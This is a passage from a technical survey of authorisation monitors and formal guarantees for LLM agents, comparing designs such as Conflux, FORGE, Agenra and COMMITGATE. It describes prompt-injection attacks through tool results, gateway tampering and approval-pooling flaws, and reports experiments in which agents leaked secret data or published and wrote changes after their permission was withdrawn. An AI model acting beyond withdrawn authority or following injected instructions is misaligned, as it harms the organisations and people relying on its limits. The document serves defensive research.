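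Others give consent more power. Santos-Grueiro requires a grant for every protected effect, and consent, an approval or a capability can serve as that grant. The grant must be live, name the exact effect and come from an issuer the policy trusts to issue grants of that type. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) allows the user's task, trusted policy or explicit consent to authorise a side effect, while documents and tool results may only inform the agent's reasoning. Every authority has an issuer, a holder, a scope and a lifetime, and the monitor treats an authority issued by a web page as invalid.

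Much of this disagreement comes from using "consent" for two different acts. A manager who may write to customers and lets Ava send this one extract is delegating part of the manager's own authority. Dina has no permission to write to the company's customers, so she delegates nothing when she agrees to let Carla see her statement. For Santos-Grueiro and for Qin and colleagues, consent that counts as authority must come from a trusted issuer, which makes it much closer to the manager's act than to Dina's. Conflux also supports the manager's act, but calls it delegation. Unless a policy authorises Dina to issue grants, all three designs can let her refusal block the message without treating her agreement as a new permission for anyone.

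The company can write a rule such as "release the statement only if Dina agrees" as a standing permission to release statements, together with a consent check that refuses until she agrees. The decisions are the same as if her consent created the permission, but her consent is only used to decide whether to block the release.

Rules with exceptions are harder to handle, such as "send the extract if company policy permits it, or if a director approves it". Here the director's approval has to turn a refusal into a permit, which a check that can only refuse cannot do. Santos-Grueiro's design can accommodate the rule because it requires only one complete justification, so the director's approval can replace a standing permission. In Conflux, somebody would have to change the access-control system or delegate, and the current runtime denies delegation. Distinguishing delegation from agreement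 removes most of the dispute, but leaves open whether an approval given in the middle of a task may add to the permissions in force. Allowing this gives an attacker a reason to trick the approver, but if it is forbidden, people in a hurry may make broad changes to permissions and forget to reverse them.

The designs also limit the approver differently. In Conflux, nobody can delegate more authority than they have. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the policy specifies whose grants to trust, so a compliance officer could approve payments that she has no power to make. Many organisations want this because it stops one person from both approving and making a payment.

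One person may also fill both roles. If Dina ran Carla's account as well as appearing in the report, she could delegate her authority and give her agreement with a single click. The system should still record the authority and the agreement separately, because they can end at different times. Her authority over the account would lapse when she changed jobs, but her agreement about her own statement could remain in force.

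### One policy language for everything

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single policy can cover permissions, audiences and agreements together, which might seem simpler than separate checks. Its monitor, FORGE, uses Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links showing which may have influenced which. Before an action runs, FORGE works out everything that follows from the rules and the graph. As in Cedar, a rule that denies the action overrides one that allows it. If no rule allows or denies the action, FORGE applies the operator's chosen default.

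They tested one such policy on a team of agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. A single rule permits a query to the US Food and Drug Administration's database only if a particular agent makes it, the user has the right role, and the query depends on a supervisor's approval from the same agent session. The rule therefore combines a permission, an approval and the history of the request. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it, and they reached the correct answer in every run. FORGE raised the mean running time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents had to obtain approval and retry after a refusal.

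Another FORGE policy lets an agent read a file only if its security clearance is at least as high as the file's classification, and email only recipients whose clearance is at least as high as its own. In five attack trials without FORGE, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker every time, despite a prompt instruction not to leak data. With the rules in force, it never sent them and still completed the legitimate task in all five trials. Five trials is a small sample. The email rule is also a blunt visibility check because it depends on the agent's clearance rather than on the data being sent, so an agent cleared for top-secret files could not send even a public price list to a recipient with a lower clearance.

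These results are a good argument for building one policy engine instead of three. The three questions remain separate, because a single engine can evaluate separate conditions using facts that different people control. The administrator would still supply the facts about permissions, and Dina would still say whether she agrees. FORGE also returns the chain of rules behind a refusal, so Ava could learn whether to go to the administrator or to Dina.

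A shared language makes it easy to combine the conditions wrongly. In Datalog, two rules with the same conclusion are alternatives. Suppose an engineer writes one rule that allows a message if the sender has permission and another that allows it if the person quoted has agreed. Either condition is then enough, so consent unintentionally becomes a substitute for permission. To require both, the engineer must put them in the same rule, or write a separate rule that denies the message when either is missing.

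Missing records need similar care, because Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. One of the rules that Palumbo and colleagues give denies a protected call that has no approval, so it fails closed if the approval record is lost. Another denies an external message that draws on both untrusted input and sensitive data. This rule does not fail closed, because if somebody forgets to label a sensitive file, the rule will not apply and the message may go out.

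### What the extra checks cost

Each added check can block more legitimate work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three checks each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate calls, independently of one another. About 14% of legitimate calls would then be refused by at least one check, and only about a fifth of tasks with ten such calls would finish without a refusal.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the downsides of several policies on AgentDojo. Its tasks include banking, travel and office work, and its attacks hide instructions in tool results. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model, and in every configuration below the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

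| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses which tools to list | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with rules about each action and argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The two FORGE policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the second completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks. The first uses information-flow rules, which refuse any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The second checks whether the user asked for the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source, so it can allow a call even after the agent has read a stranger's email. Listing fewer tools blocked fewer ordinary tasks but let more attacks through, as expected, since a listed tool accepts any recipient.

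The quality of the records also matters. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested their permission rule on 208 symbolic tasks that an agent could complete safely. When the system recorded everyone who might have written the data, the rule wrongly refused 35 of them. When it recorded only the actual contributors, the rule refused none. In both conditions, it blocked all 48 unsafe cases in a companion set. The test involved no language model, so it shows how better records affect the rule but not how they affect a working agent. Santos-Grueiro found a comparable problem with approvals. When an approval applied to an entire version of a ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read caused 16 refusals across five models.

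Refusals can sometimes help an agent complete its task. In simulated customer-service tasks, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer. When FORGE blocked an action, it gave the reason, so the agent could correct its mistake. The policies came from the same business rules the agents were supposed to follow, so a refusal usually indicated the correct action. An agent can use that kind of feedback to fix a wrong refund or a skipped step, but if the monitor refuses because Dina has not replied, the agent can only wait for her.

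## What proofs and model checking establish

A proof can cover every action that any model might propose, whereas a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the monitor and holds only under stated assumptions, so somebody still has to check that the software matches the description and meets the assumptions. Most of the proofs about agent monitors are short, so a false assumption is the most likely reason for one to fail in practice.

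### What the text alone cannot settle

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt begin with an argument for making the decision outside the model. Two runs of an agent can have the same user request and give the model exactly the same text, even though different people wrote it. In one run, part of the text is a document by someone who is allowed to update customer records. In the other, an attacker without that permission wrote the same words. A filter that uses only the request and what the model reads or produces gets identical input both times. If the filter is deterministic, it must give the same answer both times, so it either allows the attacker's update or blocks the legitimate one.

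The two runs show that no such filter can block every unauthorised action and still allow the authorised ones. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a filter that flips a coin admits the attacker's update as often as Ben's. The paper concludes that no such filter can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action, which is slightly too strong because, as the paper later acknowledges, a filter that refuses everything does guarantee this.

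Putting the author's name in a header on each document would reliably distinguish the two texts only if trusted software added the header and could tell it from a forgery, because an attacker can type a header too. The filter would then depend on a record of authorship kept outside the model. A more capable model might notice more suspicious instructions, but it would still have this problem because the attacker's words are identical to Ben's, which are not suspicious.

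### The confinement theorem

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt want to prevent what they call privilege escalation. Let I(e, a) be the set of principals who actually influenced action *a* in execution *e*, and let Pₜ(u, a) mean that principal *u* has permission for *a* at the time of dispatch, *t*. The action escalates privilege if

∃u ∈ I(e, a) such that ¬Pₜ(u, a)

The kernel cannot observe I(e, a). It has only the decision context DC(e, a), which contains the principals the system recorded. The theorem states that, under five assumptions labelled A1 to A5, no action covered by the rule escalates privilege. The proof goes through the execution one event at a time. Each read adds authors to the context and never removes any. When an action runs, the kernel has checked everyone in the context, so if the context includes everyone who had an influence, all of them have permission:

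I(e, a) ⊆ DC(e, a) and Pₜ(u, a) for all u ∈ DC(e, a) ⇒ Pₜ(u, a) for all u ∈ I(e, a)

This step is almost immediate because the definition of escalation mirrors the intersection rule. The theorem is useful mainly because it lists the conditions the rule needs to work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that any other rule using only the decision context and current permissions must either refuse more actions or allow one that somebody in the context is not permitted to perform. An organisation that finds the rule too strict therefore needs better records or different permissions.

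**A1 (mediation)** is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, and it extends to any further execution that the agent starts. If an agent can also change a customer record through a script, the theorem does not cover that change.

**Assumption A2** is that provenance is accurate, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call the most contestable assumption. The provenance store must record everyone whose input influenced the action, and it must meet the no-laundering condition. If Ava pastes an attacker's text into a document and the store lists only her as the author, the kernel applies the rule correctly but to the wrong set of people.

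A2 can fail even when every document has the right author, because an attacker can determine what the agent does by withholding messages, without writing anything the agent reads. Suppose Ben reports that a repair is complete, and a colleague then reports that the fault has returned. An attacker who controls the gateway that delivers messages to Ava's agent forwards Ben's report and withholds the colleague's, so the agent marks the repair as complete. The kernel allows the update because the decision context contains Ava and Ben, who both have permission.

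To satisfy A2, the store would have to record whoever controls the gateway as an influence. This could be very restrictive, because mail filters and search engines also select what an agent reads, and their operators rarely have permission to update another company's records. An organisation would probably declare some of these services trusted and leave them out of the context, and the guarantee would then depend on those services behaving well. A2 also requires a record of whatever influenced the choice of tool or next step. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt list this as work in progress.

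**A3, rule conformance.** The running code must apply the intersection rule. If a programmer wrote "any" where the rule has "every", the monitor would allow an action even if only one of the principals influencing it had permission. The theorem is about the rule, so it can hold even when the code is wrong.

**A4 (binding and recheck)** requires that the action that runs is the one the kernel checked, and that no policy change occurs between the last check and dispatch. Otherwise the kernel might approve an update to one customer's record while the application updates another's, or Ben might lose his permission just before dispatch. Even with A4, the guarantee holds only at dispatch. If the receiving service queues the request for an hour, Ben's permission can lapse before the record changes.

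**A5** assumes that the context is known and non-empty. The kernel could not apply the rule if the context were unknown, and would apply it to nobody if the context were empty. This is the easiest assumption to meet, because the kernel can test it on every call and refuse the call if the test fails.

The theorem covers kinds of action, not their details. If Ava and Ben may both issue refunds, a refund of the wrong amount to the wrong customer doesn't count as privilege escalation, so the separate argument check has to catch it. The theorem also takes the organisation's permissions as given, so if they are too broad, the monitor will allow too much.

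### One approval for one change

Santos-Grueiro moves the check to the commit, when the receiving service makes the change durable. This would catch a permission that lapsed while the request was in a queue. The formal model also addresses how to combine facts held by different services, a problem the confinement theorem leaves aside.

In the model, a justification is a bundle of signed claims. The policy declares which slots a justification has, and each slot takes one type of claim.

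| Slot | Example of a claim | Test at commit |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval of this change | It is live and names the whole change |
| Premise | The ticket's version when the approver saw it | The ticket is still at that version |
| Dependency | Another worker's unfinished job | The job has finished |
| Binding | The target, operation and contents | They match the request |
| Eligibility | The branch of work making the request | Nobody has cancelled it |

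Every policy requires a grant and a binding, and may leave out the other slots. Santos-Grueiro allows a change if at least one justification J is complete:

∃J ∀slot: J's claim in that slot is authentic, passes its test and names J

A stale approval therefore does no harm if another justification is still valid. It is tempting to ask each service separately whether its own condition holds, which reverses the order of the quantifiers:

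∀slot ∃J: J's claim in that slot is authentic and passes its test

Under this version, the claims can come from different justifications. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling.

In the ticket example, approval 3 was for version 7 and is still live, but the approver has revoked approval 4, which was for version 8. Suppose version 8 added a customer's complaint, and an agent now tries to close the ticket.

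| Justification | Grant | Premise | Slot-by-slot check | Santos-Grueiro's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From approval 3 | Live | Version 7, out of date | Refused | Refused |
| From approval 4 | Revoked | Version 8, current | Refused | Refused |
| Pooled | Approval 3, live | Version 8, from approval 4 | Allowed | Refused |

The slot-by-slot check lets the agent close the ticket because every claim in the pooled justification is genuine, even though the approver withdrew the only approval given after the complaint. Santos-Grueiro's rule blocks the closure because the grant and the premise refer to different justifications.

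Santos-Grueiro proves that any justification the rule accepts contains a live grant given at the ticket's current version. The proof requires that the policy include a premise, that no two justifications share an identifier, and that the services issue claims honestly. If a service reused approval 3's identifier for approval 4, or issued approval 3 with version 8 as its premise, the rule could accept a change that nobody had approved.

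The same danger arises when a monitor combines separate answers about authorisation, visibility and consent. Each answer must identify the exact action it covers, including the recipient and contents, and the monitor must confirm that all the answers identify the same action. Sometimes a simpler remedy is to include the version in the approval. If approval 3 had specified version 7, it would not have matched the ticket at version 8. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in cases constructed to show it, so it is a known risk of separating the checks but not yet a documented cause of failures in products.

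Santos-Grueiro checked the model in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The 139 theorems include 20 counterexamples that show why particular checks and assumptions are needed. In one, a monitor finds a valid justification, the approver then revokes the approval, and the service still makes the change based on the earlier finding. In another, a write bypasses the service's check. Conflux's A1 and A4 rule out the corresponding failures at dispatch.

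The check and the change must happen as a single step, which is difficult when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, because neither can freeze the other's records. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact change and the ticket service uses up as it makes that change. The proof shows that if a reservation lasts for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the change happens no later than τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to five milliseconds, the change could therefore happen up to 1.01 seconds after the reservation was issued, even if the approval was revoked in the meantime.

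Lean checked the model but not the Python services that implement it. Santos-Grueiro also reports that neither of the two prototypes spanning separate services meets the honest-issuance condition. In one of them, the premise names the ticket version that the agent observed, but the proof requires the version at which the approver gave the grant. The experiments kept the two versions equal, but a working system would have to ensure this.

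### Proofs about code that runs

Agenra has a smaller gap between proof and program because Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of its monitor in Lean, proved theorems about its functions, and compiled the same functions into the program that checks live calls. For sending Alice a report's public fields once, the proofs establish that both the user's permissions and the application's ceiling cover every effect the monitor allows, and that no permission is used beyond its quota. The message body must come from the tool that the policy names, so identical text from elsewhere does not qualify. If Agenra requires a reviewer's approval, the approval must match the exact call and works only once.

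The proofs also show that a confidential source cannot contribute to an outgoing message unless its data passes through a declared release step, such as the tool that selects the report's public fields. This result assumes that the system tracks every dependency between values and that the release step removes what it should. It does not cover leaks through timing or through files that a tool reads without declaring them.

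Outside the core, Shivakumar and colleagues trust the Python code that translates policies and invokes tools, the Lean compiler, and the directory that supplies Alice's address. They also rely on the policy to include every necessary rule. Their example policy required the message body to come from the field-selecting tool but did not restrict that tool's input, so an attacker's text could pass through it and use up the one message to Alice. Adding a rule about the input fixed this, but a proof about the core could not have supplied the missing rule.

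The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, but many agents issue several calls together. If two messages to Alice reached a monitor without a lock at the same time, both might pass the quota check before either was counted, and both might be sent. Agenra prevents this with a lock, which it holds until it has processed the current call's result, so a slow tool can delay the agent's other calls.

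Agenra also counts a call against the quota before the tool runs and does not restore the quota if the tool fails. If the mail server times out, Alice may have received nothing, but the agent cannot try again. This prevents a duplicate when the first message did go out. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another Lean-verified guardrail, similarly records a reservation before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

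Some of Agenra's proofs concern changes to the policy. Widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, and a later one lets it delete file A once. Agenra counts each call against the earliest permission that fits and has quota left. If an administrator widens the B permission to cover either file and the agent deletes A first, that call uses up the widened permission and the agent can no longer delete B. The agent could instead delete A twice, which the old policy did not allow.

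Lean can certify that a revision keeps every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test this. The checks certified all 21 that kept the old sequences and none of the 30 that lost some. A certified revision may still be unsafe, because it can allow new sequences as well. For example, raising Alice's quota from one message to two keeps every old sequence but also allows a second message.

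An organisation can also try to prove that its policy has a particular safety property, such as that secret data never reaches the agent's context. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to write a Lean proof that the property holds over sequences of any length, or to find a sequence that breaks it. Lean checks the result, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false proof. People still have to decide which properties to check.

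### Disclosures that no single run reveals

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor that judges one run at a time cannot enforce some policies exactly, however well it has been verified. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell other people which slots are free in the user's calendar, but the reasons for the busy slots must not affect what it offers. Two versions of a week have the same free slots but differ in the reason for one busy slot. The assistant offers slot 10 if the reason is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Both offers are accurate, so a check on either one on its own would find nothing wrong. But someone who knew how the assistant behaved could learn about the interview from the slot it offered.

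For a run *t*, let low(t) be the request and other ordinary inputs, hi(t) the sensitive context, and D the part of that context that the purpose allows to matter. In the example, D gives the free and busy slots without the reasons. Let out(t) be the parts of the disclosure that the policy cares about. A set of runs satisfies the policy if, for every pair of runs *t* and *t′* in it,

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ out(t) = out(t′)

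A set with only one run always satisfies this requirement, because a run agrees with itself. A monitor that checks each run alone and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run, so it misses every violation. Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of runs a hyperproperty. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the ingredients of their proof are decades old.

The proof is correct, but its result depends heavily on the condition that the monitor never raises a false alarm. A monitor could stop the leak by blocking every offer after the assistant has read the reasons, but it would also block many harmless offers. Conflux and the Datalog monitor FORGE already refuse some harmless actions for the sake of security. The theorem shows that, for this kind of policy, per-call checks must either miss violations or refuse some compliant runs, but this is not an argument against using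 them.

Comparing runs is difficult because a language model's output can vary at random. An assistant might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in another for reasons unrelated to the interview. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent, so an auditor can only gather statistical evidence.

Prevention is simpler in this example. If the assistant receives a calendar with the reasons removed, its offers cannot depend on them. Pandey and colleagues accept that their theorem does not rule this out. Conflux's read-access check would not withhold the reasons, because users are allowed to read their own calendars. Somebody would have to prepare the reduced version, and the assistant then could not help with tasks that need the reasons, such as deciding which meeting to move.

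The paper's title refers to a broader problem, that permitted actions can add up to something the user did not permit. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier actions can often catch this within one run. Pandey and colleagues gave agents a calendar task with a limit on the total amount they could disclose. Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, through disclosures that were each permitted. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose made little difference, and 20 of 60 runs still exceeded the limit. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

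Pandey and colleagues also divided authorisation failures into eight classes and worked out which ones each of six existing safeguards could detect from what it observes. Asking a person to approve each tool call detected none. Task Shield, which compares actions with the user's goal, detected one. The designs that track data flow did better. RTBAS detected three classes, CaMeL five, and Fides and SAFEFLOW seven each. All six safeguards missed the class that can be detected only by comparing runs.

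These counts come from reading the published designs without running the software, so they are upper limits that a faulty implementation might not reach. They also depend on how the failures were divided into classes. The finding that none of the six designs compares runs is more solid, because it follows from what each design observes. Conflux, Agenra and FORGE were not in the survey, but they also judge one run at a time, so the theorem applies to them.

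To illustrate the theorem, Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge scheduling runs like the one above, one step at a time. Eight approved every step in 30 trials, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, objected in three. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 trials. The single-run result is hardly surprising, since neither run is wrong by itself. The models could use the comparison when they had it, but the published counts include no pairs without a leak, so we cannot tell from them how often the models would raise a false alarm.

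In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an early analysis over 80 scheduling runs found a statistically significant difference between the outputs for calendars with different hidden reasons. When Pandey and colleagues read the outputs, they saw that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. The early result was a false alarm, caused by software that had counted a word that appeared in different phrasings. They concluded that the model had not leaked the reasons. An auditor who compares runs has to decide in advance which differences matter.

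### Searching a model of the monitor

Model checking replaces a general argument with a computer search through every possibility in a small model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built a model checker called SLED. The user describes a defence, some principals and their permissions, documents, tools and a property to test. At each step, SLED tries every well-formed proposal that a language model could make, including foolish and malicious ones, up to a stated limit, without running a language model. It then reports that the whole model has no violations, that it found none within the limit, that a particular sequence breaks the property, or that it could not evaluate the model.

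The description must include any code that the agent might start later. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt showed this with 20 tasks, 12 of which depended on such code. SLED had to treat all 12 as potential violations when it left the code out. With the code included, it found seven tasks safe and five with an unsafe branch, which came from a defence the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

The number of possible sequences grows very quickly. For a setting with 10 principals, eight inputs and 10 actions, SLED had listed more than 188 million sequences at search depth three when it reached its one-hour time limit. It finished at that depth in only three of 12 settings, and in none at depth four. Raising the limit in Agenra's search tool from six events to eight increased the number of steps it examined from 66,575 to 12.3 million, and the time from under a second to more than two and a half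 minutes. Such searches can expose a flaw in a rule, but they cannot cover every sequence of actions in a working organisation.

A companion tool, SLED-V, examines the defence's rules directly, using automated solvers to check properties. When a property holds, SLED-V weakens individual rules to see whether the property then fails. If it never fails, the original result was no evidence that the defence was doing anything. However, the reference model has only one principal, one action and one permission, so it cannot represent a case in which Ava has permission and Ben does not, which is the case the intersection rule is meant to handle.

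Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared provenance records on symbolic tasks from a set of 351 cases. An agent could safely complete 208 of the cases, could not safely complete 95, and was vulnerable to an unauthorised action in the other 48. The comparison also included a version of the rule that checks only the person who made the request.

| Whose permissions the rule checked | Mean number of principals | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases allowed |
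|---|---|---|---|
| The requester only | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| The actual contributors | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Checking only the requester, which resembles the common practice of letting an agent act with its user's permissions, stopped none of the vulnerable cases. The rule made no errors when it had authenticated provenance, a reliable record of the actual contributors. This is roughly what the theorem predicts, since the test supplied the accurate records that A2 assumes.

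Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran small language models on AgentDojo, but the models only read data and never tried to change anything, so the runs could not test whether the monitor stops unauthorised changes. They therefore draw no conclusions from these runs about how well Conflux blocks harmful actions or how many useful ones it would also block.

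## Experiments on when and where the check is made

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made an early attempt to measure how often LLM agents act on facts that may have changed since the agents checked them. Of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, they kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call reads something, such as a calendar, that a later call assumes is still the same, and 56 of the 66 tasks met this definition. The count is high because the definition covers most tasks in which an agent looks something up and then acts on it. Nobody attacked the agents, so the count does not measure how often these gaps cause harm.

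The researchers tested three remedies on an agent based on GPT-4o. In the first, a model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that leave a gap between checking and acting, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. In the second, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked pairs that could form a vulnerable sequence, and a monitor halted the agent when such a pair came up. This detector caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

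The third remedy fused two tools into one, so that the second call followed the first without waiting for the model. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three remedies, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

Fusing the calls helped much more than the other two measures because most of the gap between calls was model processing time. But the second call is sent before the model can process the first result, so fusing suits only pairs of calls that need no judgement in between. An approval can also still lapse during a 0.07-second gap if the two calls go to different services.

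### Whether agents notice a change

Santos-Grueiro built COMMITGATE, a monitor that allows a change only if one complete, current justification covers it. To see what agents do without it, he gave five models 18 tasks that involved writing to locally running services. He instructed the agents in the system prompt to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. After the agent prepared the change or first tried to write it, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact the approval depended on.

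Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice of the change with the result of the preparation, or had a tool for querying the current status. Each model faced 36 changes under each condition. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished its task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
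| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused many of its runs under a cyber-misuse filter that also catches harmless security work. The remaining runs are therefore not a random sample.

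Without a notice, agents could have detected 14 of the 36 changes by rereading the ticket or page, but the four models with full data still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those 14. An agent could not reasonably be expected to detect a withdrawn approval that none of its tools would show. A notice helped every model, but it helped Qwen less because in 12 of its 15 failures Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

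The status tool helped GPT much more than the other models. GPT queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet queried it in 12 runs, and its count fell from 30 to 22. Gemma queried it in 6 and Qwen in none, and their counts barely changed. Even a diligent agent can miss a withdrawal, because the owner may withdraw approval between the agent's last check and its action.

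A separate study by Santos-Grueiro tested whether models make the right decision when software tells them that a fact is stale. An explicit flag marked records that were no longer valid, and the models had to commit or abort each record. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged records. Gemma and Sonnet committed none, but they also aborted more than half of the 54 valid records. GPT committed 4 flagged records and aborted all 54 valid ones, on the grounds that it could not recheck them. An ordinary program would have read the flag, aborted every flagged record and committed every valid one.

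The same 18 service tasks also ran on a protected path, where the service rechecked authority as it made each write. No unauthorised write got through, but this was guaranteed because the service and the grader applied the same rule. The service refused no writes in runs where nothing had changed. In 42 of each model's protected runs, something had changed but a permitted way forward remained, such as renewing an out-of-date fact. GPT found it in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were refusals by its provider.

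### Success without authority

Benchmark scores can miss unauthorised actions. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard agent benchmark, and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change to the database. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in all 12 unprotected runs. The official scorer gave every run full marks because it compares only the final state of the database with the expected one.

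The coding tasks show the same thing in longer work. Agents running on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, fixed two old bugs in the Python library Requests. They edited the code, ran the tests, committed the result and asked a release service to publish it. The service held separate permissions for production and for staging, where developers try out a release. One version of the service checked only that the published code had not changed since the agent last saw it. The protected version also checked the permission in the same step as publication.

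GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice. After the owner silently withdrew permission for production, the service without a permission check published all 12 releases there, and the protected service published none. In the runs where the owner had not withdrawn permission, the protected service published all 12 releases.

The 12-to-0 result is close to inevitable, since a service that never reads a permission cannot detect that it has been withdrawn. I put more weight on what the agents did. None of them checked the permission's status before first trying to publish, and all the code they published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorised releases. After a refusal, they published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. This recovery was easy because the release instructions had named staging as the fallback. The Qwen and Gemma runs are weak evidence here, because those models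 published in only 2 of 32 runs and mostly ran out of steps.

### Approval that arrives before the change

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. It shows the state at the time the model requests the write, then runs the call after approval without checking again. Santos-Grueiro tested each of the five models on five cases in which an owner changed something between the request and the execution. Of the 25 runs, 23 got as far as the change, and in those LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorised writes that were pending. In matching runs with COMMITGATE attached, the monitor refused all 28.

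This is better evidence for a check outside the model than the service tasks are. The model had no turn between the owner's change and the execution, so a more careful model would have done no better. Work also continued after the refusals. In all 20 protected runs with the four models other than Qwen, the agent first reread the ticket, and those agents then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

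A correct refusal can still be a nuisance, as one case shows. An approver agreed to two changes to a ticket at version 7, and every model sent both in one message. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain on its own applied the second change, while COMMITGATE refused it. An approver who had meant to allow both would probably prefer LangChain's result. After the refusal, GPT, Gemma and Fable obtained a fresh approval, Sonnet read the ticket and stopped, and Qwen kept sending its calls together and never completed the second change.

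The problem comes from tying an approval to the whole ticket when the approver cared about only part of it. In another test, Santos-Grueiro compared approvals tied to a service-wide counter with approvals tied only to the facts relevant to each change. The counter caused refusals in all nine harmless cases, and the narrower approvals caused none. Both versions refused all six cases that had lost their authority. Someone has to work out which facts are relevant, and leaving one out would let a bad change through.

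### Rechecking too early

Even a second check just before the write can come too early. Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held tickets. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed.

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the recheck | Approval withdrawn after the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket service checks only the ticket's version | Applied | Applied |
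| Agent's software rechecks both services, then writes | Refused | Applied |
| A separate stage rechecks both services, then writes | Refused | Applied |
| Ticket service uses up a reservation as it writes | Refused | Refused |

All 15 runs in each cell had the same outcome, but the model only copied out a prepared change, so 15 repetitions are not much stronger evidence than one. The table is best read as a demonstration that the race condition can still occur despite an ordinary recheck.

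Every withdrawal in the table came before the approval service issued a reservation. When Santos-Grueiro simulated a withdrawal after that point, the ticket service could still use the reservation until it expired, which is consistent with the proof in the last section. An organisation that wants withdrawal to take effect at once would need reservations it can cancel, or a way for the two services to commit together.

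When a single service holds all the facts, it can close the gap between the check and the write by itself. In 96 scripted runs across three such systems, a service that checked everything as it made the change was exactly as safe without COMMITGATE in front of it as with it, so the safety came from joining the check to the write. COMMITGATE did refuse some calls earlier and identify missing evidence, and one evaluator could be reused for different services.

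### How long the check takes

COMMITGATE's signed certificates added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step, compared with a simpler program that made the same decision from the same evidence. That figure excludes the time taken by the check itself. The complete path, in which the software checks the evidence, issues a reservation and uses it up, took about 47 milliseconds on a desktop and up to 57 with the services on two cloud machines. Most of that time was spent issuing and using the reservation, each of which requires a write to disk.

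Fifty milliseconds is short compared with the 1.70 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong's agent took between calls. Delay matters more when many agents work at once, because a reservation may expire before anyone uses it. With sixteen client processes changing different tickets, about 96% of changes finished within a reservation lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and all finished within a second. When Santos-Grueiro ran sixteen workers through a single client process, the typical wait to use a reservation was 342 milliseconds, and almost nothing finished within 100 milliseconds.

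A longer lifetime would fix that, but it would also keep a withdrawn approval usable for longer. It would not help when several agents try to change the same ticket at once. When sixteen clients tried this, one succeeded and the other fifteen were refused because the ticket's version had changed. No unauthorised change got through, but the fifteen had to start again.

### What a tool call leaves out

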